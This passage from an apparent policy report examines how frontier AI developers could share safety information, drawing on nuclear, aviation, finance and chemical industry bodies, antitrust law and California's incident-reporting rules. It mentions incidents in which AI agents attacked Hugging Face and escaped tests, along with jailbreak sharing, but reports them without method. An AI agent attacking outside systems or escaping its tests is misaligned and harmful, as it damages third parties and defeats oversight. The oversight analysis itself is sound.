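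The Act covers AI safety information only if it concerns a danger to a computer system. It would clearly cover signs that hackers were trying to steal a model from Anthropic's servers. It would probably also cover the technical traces that OpenAI's agents left when they attacked Hugging Face, since the Act applies to harm to a system whether a person or a program caused it. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen falls outside the Act, as do test results about biology or deception, because these needn't threaten the security of anyone's computer.

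The Act may not cover distillation either, because it excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Copying a model through stolen accounts goes further than that, but paying for access and asking a great many questions may not.

The Act's protection has been unreliable. Congress originally gave the Act ten years, until 30 September 2025, and has since let it lapse twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). The latest short extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of 4 December, Congress had not extended the Act again.

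MeriTalk reports that Section 1706 of the House's defence bill would renew the Act until 2035, and that 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep it. The section would also add a definition of AI, but it remains a cybersecurity measure. If the Act lapsed, companies could still consult the 2014 statement to see how the federal agencies view threat sharing, though the statement wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

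### Is the law the main obstacle?

AI developers have shared a good deal of information without an antitrust exemption. FMF members say they have exchanged jailbreak repositories, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Three rivals pooled some information about distillation and have spent months discussing a standards body. No antitrust authority is publicly known to have challenged any of this.

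The limited exchange of information about distillation is the best evidence that antitrust law holds companies back. The companies had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, so it is plausible that legal doubt limited the exchange, as Bloomberg's sources said. Just Security also cites the lack of a coordinated response to distillation as an example of antitrust fear deterring useful cooperation. By contrast, companies have more obvious reasons to stay silent about their own failures, such as embarrassment and lost customers.

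The companies' behaviour towards the Justice Department, however, suggests that their fear of antitrust law was bearable. Woodward said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, and that none had asked for one. The FMF's sharing agreement was then almost eighteen months old. A company that badly wanted to share something and feared only antitrust law would presumably have asked. A request would reveal the company's plans and might bring an unwelcome answer, but if those drawbacks were enough to deter it, the fear was presumably not severe.

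An exemption might change little, as the invented figures from the two-firm example show. In that example, sending a jailbreak left the sender 4 worse off, and companies that expected a long relationship could keep sharing if each had about a 7% chance a month of noticing that the other withheld. If fear of a lawsuit adds 2 to the sender's loss, the required chance rises to about 17%. For an admission of the sender's own failure, the same fear raises the required chance from about 17% to 44%. An exemption would bring it back down to 17%, but that would not help if the real chance of noticing is close to zero.

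Sharing information also carries legal risks besides antitrust. Trade secrets lose their protection if the owner doesn't take reasonable care to keep them secret. A confidentiality agreement solves most of that problem, and the remaining risk is greater for valuable training methods than for jailbreaks. Contracts help less with liability, and an antitrust exemption would not stop plaintiffs from using a rival's written warning as evidence.

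Export controls apply to information as well as goods. Sending controlled technical information abroad can count as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and all the large developers employ people from many countries. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the end of June 2026 but reserved the right to reconsider. A lawyer aware of this might well hesitate to approve a detailed report on what a new model can do.

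Public-records requests are a concern only when information reaches the government. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when officials might have to disclose what companies give them voluntarily. The risk of disclosure could discourage companies from using a government office as a go-between, but it can't explain why one company would keep a warning from another in a private channel. The Banks and Schiff bill would require notices to the Justice Department, which would create the same risk, so the bill would exempt those notices from disclosure.

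## Which institutional features make exchange substantive

Competition law leaves AI developers room to warn each other about jailbreaks and escaped agents, but they may still keep quiet. Nuclear operators, airlines, banks and chemical companies were tempted to do the same long before AI, and each industry got a body meant to overcome that temptation. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) named aviation and nuclear energy as industries with lessons for AI.

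### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to the Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The failure at one plant hurt every operator, and in December 1979 the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves. The article recommends the industry's response as a model for AI.

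INPO sends teams to inspect each plant and gives the plant a numerical grade. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators, who know where a plant's staff are likely to hide problems. The other companies' chief executives see the grades, but the public doesn't. Claims Journal (2010) reports that the chief executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, and that executives of poorly performing plants must answer for those plants. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal-fired ones.

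A bad grade can also cost an operator money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators share the bill if the cost of an accident at any American reactor exceeds that reactor's own insurance, and each can owe more than $100 million per reactor. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, writes that this makes the plants each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. James Ellis, who led INPO from 2005 to 2012, listed insurance rates, confidentiality and pressure from the rest of the industry among its means of holding operators to account.

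The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs up INPO. According to King and Lenox's 2000 study of the chemical industry, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Even from two cases, an operator can see that ignoring INPO is risky.

The standard account of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. Wolak and Taylor, who compared how the nuclear and financial sectors manage risk, also credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, which suggests they broke down much less often.

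It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident, and owners had commercial reasons to keep their plants running. INPO also failed to prevent serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the regulator stopping it. The case for INPO therefore depends more on how well its incentives fit together than on any measured effect.

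### Aviation: reports to a neutral party

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to TWA, its competitor, where it might have prevented the crash.

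The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA understands aircraft and has no power to punish pilots.

When a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the sender with questions. They then remove the name and other identifying details, return the identifying part to the sender, and add the rest to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

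The sender gets something in return for reporting. If the FAA later finds out from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the breach was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot whom the FAA found in violation during the previous five years can't use it.

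ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year and has received more than two million in total. These figures show that people trust the system enough to use it, but they don't measure how dangerous flying is, because a rise could mean more hazards or more willingness to report them. Airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but aircraft, simulators and collision warnings have also improved, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of ASRS from the effects of those improvements.

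The main difference between the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is that individuals report to ASRS, whereas the FMF's members are companies. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take, but no single agency can rule out the lawsuits and lost customers that frontier developers fear. An AI equivalent of ASRS might work better if it accepted reports from individual engineers, who often know about a failure before their company's lawyers do.

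### Finance: colour codes and silent members

Banks and other financial companies have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). Senders use a common set of labels, called the Traffic Light Protocol, to show how widely a message may be shared. Red limits a message to its recipients. Amber lets them tell colleagues, and clients where necessary, who need the information to protect themselves. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows publication.

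Suppose attackers break into a bank through a fake invoice. The bank could mark the sender's address green, so that thousands of companies can block it, and mark the description of its own damaged systems red, to restrict who sees it. It could also send the warning anonymously, so that other banks learn about the attack but not which competitor suffered it.

Anonymity makes sharing information less risky, but it also hides which members never share. Outsiders have little systematic evidence on how many FS-ISAC members only read what others send. A related US government programme for automatically exchanging attack data gives some idea of the problem. In 2018, according to press reports, only a handful of the roughly 200 outside organisations connected to it were sending data back. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protected them from lawsuits over such sharing, so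 legal protection was not enough to get most of them to contribute.

Passive members do little harm in a group of thousands. A small credit union that blocks the addresses on a shared list makes itself safer without making anyone else less safe, and it may have few discoveries to share. The FMF has six members, all with large security teams. If three of them only read what the others shared, the channel would lose half its possible sources.

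Some AI companies are already copying the financial model. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition led by Nvidia, has announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange to pass on information about threats from AI agents. Most of the FMF's members have not joined the alliance. Most earlier exchanges don't publish how many participants contribute, and the new one would improve on them if it did.

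### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the chemical industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Nash, who studied environmental codes in several industries, observes that trade associations impose such codes where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989.

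Every member had to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices with many workshops for sharing what worked. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

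In *Policing Pollution*, an early critical report for an Australian research council, Cunningham (1994) identified collective-action problems in the programme, since each company could enjoy the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others.

King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care became cleaner. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry, so that a large paint factory would not be rated worse than a small one merely because it emitted more.

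Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar companies. In King and Lenox's main company-level estimate, the gap was 0.045 a year, on a scale where 1 is roughly the typical spread between comparable facilities. The gap was not statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the programme made members worse, but were more confident that it hadn't made them better.

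Another test compared the years before and after the programme began. The table uses King and Lenox's estimates to show by how many percentage points each group's yearly reduction in emissions increased.

| Method | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Companies, allowing for fixed differences | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Facilities | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Facilities, allowing for fixed differences | +19.3 | +10.7 |

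Non-members sped up more in every row. King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before, which fits the company figures better than the facility figures. One explanation they offer is that when every member can point to the same code, outsiders find it harder to pick out the worst polluters, and the pressure moves to companies that didn't join.

The study has two limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison, and emissions are only part of what the code covers. Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. A programme can apparently change what members do about one danger and fail on another, so Responsible Care seems to have had some real effect.

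By 2002 the industry had responded to the criticism by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. This is good evidence that the rules became stricter, but much weaker evidence that members then polluted less, since auditors can confirm that a company has a management system without measuring its emissions.

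### How each feature changes the incentive to share

A company deciding whether to warn a rival weighs what it would lose by giving the warning against what it would lose by staying silent. Most of the features below change one of these two losses.

A narrow scope makes disclosure less risky. Ellis described INPO as concerned with nuclear safety "and nothing else", so an operator that admits a fault has little reason to fear a discussion of its prices. A narrow scope also brings together the engineers who can act on a report, which is one of the FMF's reasons for keeping its own scope narrow. But a scope that is too narrow can miss new problems, such as badly configured tests.

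Reciprocity discourages silence if a member that sends nothing also receives nothing. A forum could give full access only to members that have contributed in the past six months. Members might then send trivial reports to stay eligible, so someone would have to judge report quality. ASRS works without reciprocity because it offers legal protection, which suggests that senders need some reward, but that it can take several forms.

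A neutral intermediary can pass on a warning without naming its source. If Meta and Microsoft report different halves of an attack, the intermediary's technical staff can combine the reports and warn all six members. The staff have to understand the subject, because a lawyer would remove the word "Microsoft" from a report but might leave in a prompt format that only Microsoft uses. Even good staff can't guarantee anonymity in a forum of six, where each recipient has only five other members to consider.

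Protection for those who share information works best when it is limited. ASRS protects pilots who quickly report honest mistakes, but leaves crimes and accidents to the authorities. A similar rule for AI might stop plaintiffs from using a warning sent promptly to rivals as evidence against the sender, while still letting them sue over the incident itself. Developers have reason to want this, because a company that expects a lawsuit will be careful about what it writes to anyone. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

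INPO differs most clearly from Responsible Care in its ability to detect withholding, because its inspectors examine plants in person. An AI forum could let an auditor compare a member's internal records with what it sent to the others. Suppose a company had 40 findings in a year that it should have shared, but withheld 10. An auditor who checked five of the 40 at random would have a 78% chance of finding at least one that was withheld. The auditor would need a complete list, though, and an engineer can leave an embarrassing finding off it.

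Detecting a company's silence matters little if there are no consequences. A bad grade from INPO embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers, raises insurance costs and may prompt a visit from the regulator. In the two-firm example, companies that expected a short relationship needed a 67% monthly chance of noticing a rival's silence. A penalty of twice a report's value to its recipient would reduce that to 25%. But penalties can't make up for very poor detection. If the monthly chance were 1%, even companies that expected a long relationship would need a penalty about 38 times the report's value.

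Who imposes the penalty also matters. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how much an industry's members can punish each other. An outside body may have more freedom. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break the public promises they made in the White House Accord. This would do little to stop companies from withholding information in the FMF, because a company that promised only to share voluntarily can stay silent without clearly breaking its promise.

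Aggregate figures help outsiders judge a forum without seeing its secrets, but the chemical case shows that a single total can mislead. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, so Responsible Care's managers could have claimed a great success. Only the public data on individual factories revealed that members had done no better than nonmembers. Figures for the FMF as a whole would reveal less than factory-level data did, but a forum that had to publish its yearly number of repairs would at least have a reason to want some.

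An outside authority gives members a reason to make the forum work if it could impose stricter rules should the forum fail. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King found that effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation or on the power of non-governmental organisations to discipline members, and often use third parties to check compliance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance, where he thinks self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

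Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes three ways self-regulation programmes fail, and different features address each. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones, which entry checks can prevent. Members may stop trying after they join, which calls for inspection. Companies may also enjoy the benefits without joining, which only a law or a strong commercial reason to join will stop.

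### Confidentiality against accountability

INPO's defenders say that operators are frank because the public never sees the grades, while King and Lenox argue that Responsible Care failed partly because outsiders couldn't see what members were doing. Both can be right, because INPO and Responsible Care keep different things secret from different people.

| Body | Who knows whose failure it was | Who learns from it | Who can act against the company or person |
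|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Inspectors and other chief executives | All operators | Insurers and the NRC |
| ASRS | NASA's analysts, briefly | Anyone | The FAA, but only with evidence from elsewhere |
| FS-ISAC | Nobody, if the sender stays anonymous | Members | Nobody, if the sender stays anonymous |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mainly the company itself | Members, through workshops | The association, which expelled nobody |

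INPO discloses names to people who can act but not to the public, while ASRS removes names and publishes the lessons. In the early years of Responsible Care, nobody who could have punished a company had reliable information about its performance. King and Lenox propose that "informed outsiders" check members and administer the penalties. A regulator or an independent auditor could do this and keep the details confidential.

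The FMF's confidential reports are therefore defensible, but somebody outside the member companies should be able to read them. An auditor could confirm once a year that the members had exchanged useful warnings, without revealing any of them. The auditor's independence would still be in doubt if the members chose and paid the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they keep getting work.

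### Voluntary sharing against mandatory reporting

Governments can also require companies to report incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts, recommended such a system in June, and California passed a law that September. Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to inform law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Members of the public can submit reports too, and the law protects employees who disclose serious risks (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

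The California law combines several features from older industries. It sets a civil penalty for companies that don't comply. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, it also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so developers can be fairly frank without the details reaching the press. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports.

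The law's threshold for reporting is high, however. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), companies must report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, so a company could plausibly have concluded that it didn't have to report the attack. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to incidents in which companies lose control of their models.

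In November, state agencies working with outside experts recommended widening the range of reportable incidents and shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. If both changes had applied in July, OpenAI would have had to inform California by 22 July, two days after it linked its agents to the attack. Under a 15-day deadline, it could have waited until 4 August.

The FMF's brief warns that short deadlines may lead to premature reports, because a company can't produce a reliable analysis of causes at once. That is true, but a law can set separate deadlines for the first notice and the analysis. American aviation rules already require an airline to notify accident investigators immediately and give it ten days to file a written report. An AI developer could likewise report within 48 hours that agents had escaped from a certain kind of test, and explain how later.

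Neither the present law nor the faster deadline would by itself help a rival, because the report goes to the state and the yearly summary would come too late. The November recommendations come closer to passing on lessons when the state orders an emergency shutdown of a model. The emergency office would then have to investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Sending other developers a short anonymous alert after every serious report would be more useful.

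The recommendations also aim to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. California would license the organisations that test models and could withdraw the licence of any that lost its independence, and state officials might assign auditors to companies. The auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. Random Length News lists independent testing throughout training, development and deployment among the proposals. An auditor with that much access could notice incidents a company had failed to report. These measures all need legislation, and lawmakers could introduce new bills only from 7 December.

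If companies must report every near miss, they may investigate fewer of them to avoid finding something they would have to report. Aviation suggests a sensible division, with compulsory reports for accidents and voluntary, protected reports for lesser events. The two channels have coexisted for half a century, so a legal duty to report doesn't have to destroy voluntary sharing. This depends on the FAA keeping its promise not to use voluntary reports for punishment.

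Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed something like the voluntary half for AI in October 2026. In The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he cites aviation as his model and suggests that interested countries start with common incident categories. He also wants to learn from near misses that businesses and governments notice while using AI. This would help with detection because a developer can't withhold near misses that its customers have already reported.

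### How far the comparisons hold

Nuclear operators rarely competed for the same customers when they founded INPO. Most were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so a utility in Michigan lost nothing when a plant in Florida became more reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to the same companies, and a safer rival may win some of those customers. King and Lenox list the limited competition among nuclear operators, their small number and the presence of the NRC as possible reasons why INPO did better than Responsible Care.

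AI developers compete more directly than nuclear utilities did when they founded INPO, but that may not rule out substantive exchange. Many American reactors have sold their electricity in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and INPO survived the change. By then it was two decades old, with habits and insurance rules in place, so its survival doesn't show that fierce competitors could have founded it. Airlines are also somewhat encouraging. They have always competed for the same passengers, but they generally don't advertise that they crash less than their rivals.

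A harder problem is that AI has few agreed measures of failure. A nuclear inspector can count unplanned shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and a chemical plant can weigh what it emits. But a developer that finds twice as many jailbreaks as last year may have a weaker model or a better search team. Without a common measure, an insurer can't easily charge a careless developer more, and a researcher can't repeat King and Lenox's comparison for members and non-members of the FMF. The FMF's draft severity scale for jailbreaks could eventually help, if developers apply it the same way. Live Science's article adds that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and that a reactor is harder to hide than the numerical weights that make up a trained model.

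AI also changes faster than nuclear plants do. INPO typically inspects a plant about every two years, and the plant changes little between visits. A frontier developer can release several models in that time. Inspectors would have to be present almost continuously, which is one argument for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

Shared liability might be the part of the nuclear model that transfers best. Frontier developers have no such arrangement, but suppose six of them had to split equally the cost of any AI accident above a set limit, and one caused $6 billion of damage beyond it. Each would pay $1 billion, so each would have a strong reason to warn the others about a dangerous mistake. But the developer at fault would pay only a sixth of the excess, which might make it less careful. Price-Anderson limits this problem by making each plant carry its own insurance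 first and by leaving inspection to INPO and the NRC.

One advantage for AI is that a forum of every leading developer would be small, whereas King and Lenox's sample of the chemical industry had about 1,500 companies. In a group of six, members can more easily notice when one of them isn't sharing information than in a group of hundreds, and each has more to lose if the forum collapses.

### The FMF and the planned authority compared

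The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no confirmed launch, so its ratings are based on reported plans. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, argued that design choices would decide whether a regulator modeled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, could work for AI. FINRA can fine its members, but 李 reports that the AI version's membership is still undecided.

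"Not known" in the table often means that the answer may be in a document the companies haven't published. The FMF clearly has some of the features that make sharing easier, but it has not publicly shown that it has the features that create consequences for staying silent.

| Feature | Frontier Model Forum | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Present: three categories of information | Not known: its tasks are broad, and no rule yet says what members would share |
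| Reciprocity | Not known: sharing is voluntary and the terms are secret | Not known |
| Neutral intermediary with technical staff | Not known: the forum has staff, but members oversee it and the staff's role in exchanges is unclear | Not known: outside experts are candidates for advisory posts |
| Protection of the sharer | Present in part: limits on use, but no known shield against lawsuits | Not known |
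| Detection of withholding | Not known: no audit of the channel is public | Not known: it would accredit auditors, but their access to incident records is unsettled |
| Consequences | Not known: no penalty is public | Not known: the plan sets out no enforcement powers |
| Publication of aggregate figures | Absent | Not known |
| Outside authority | Absent: no regulator supervises the channel | Absent at launch, under the current plan |
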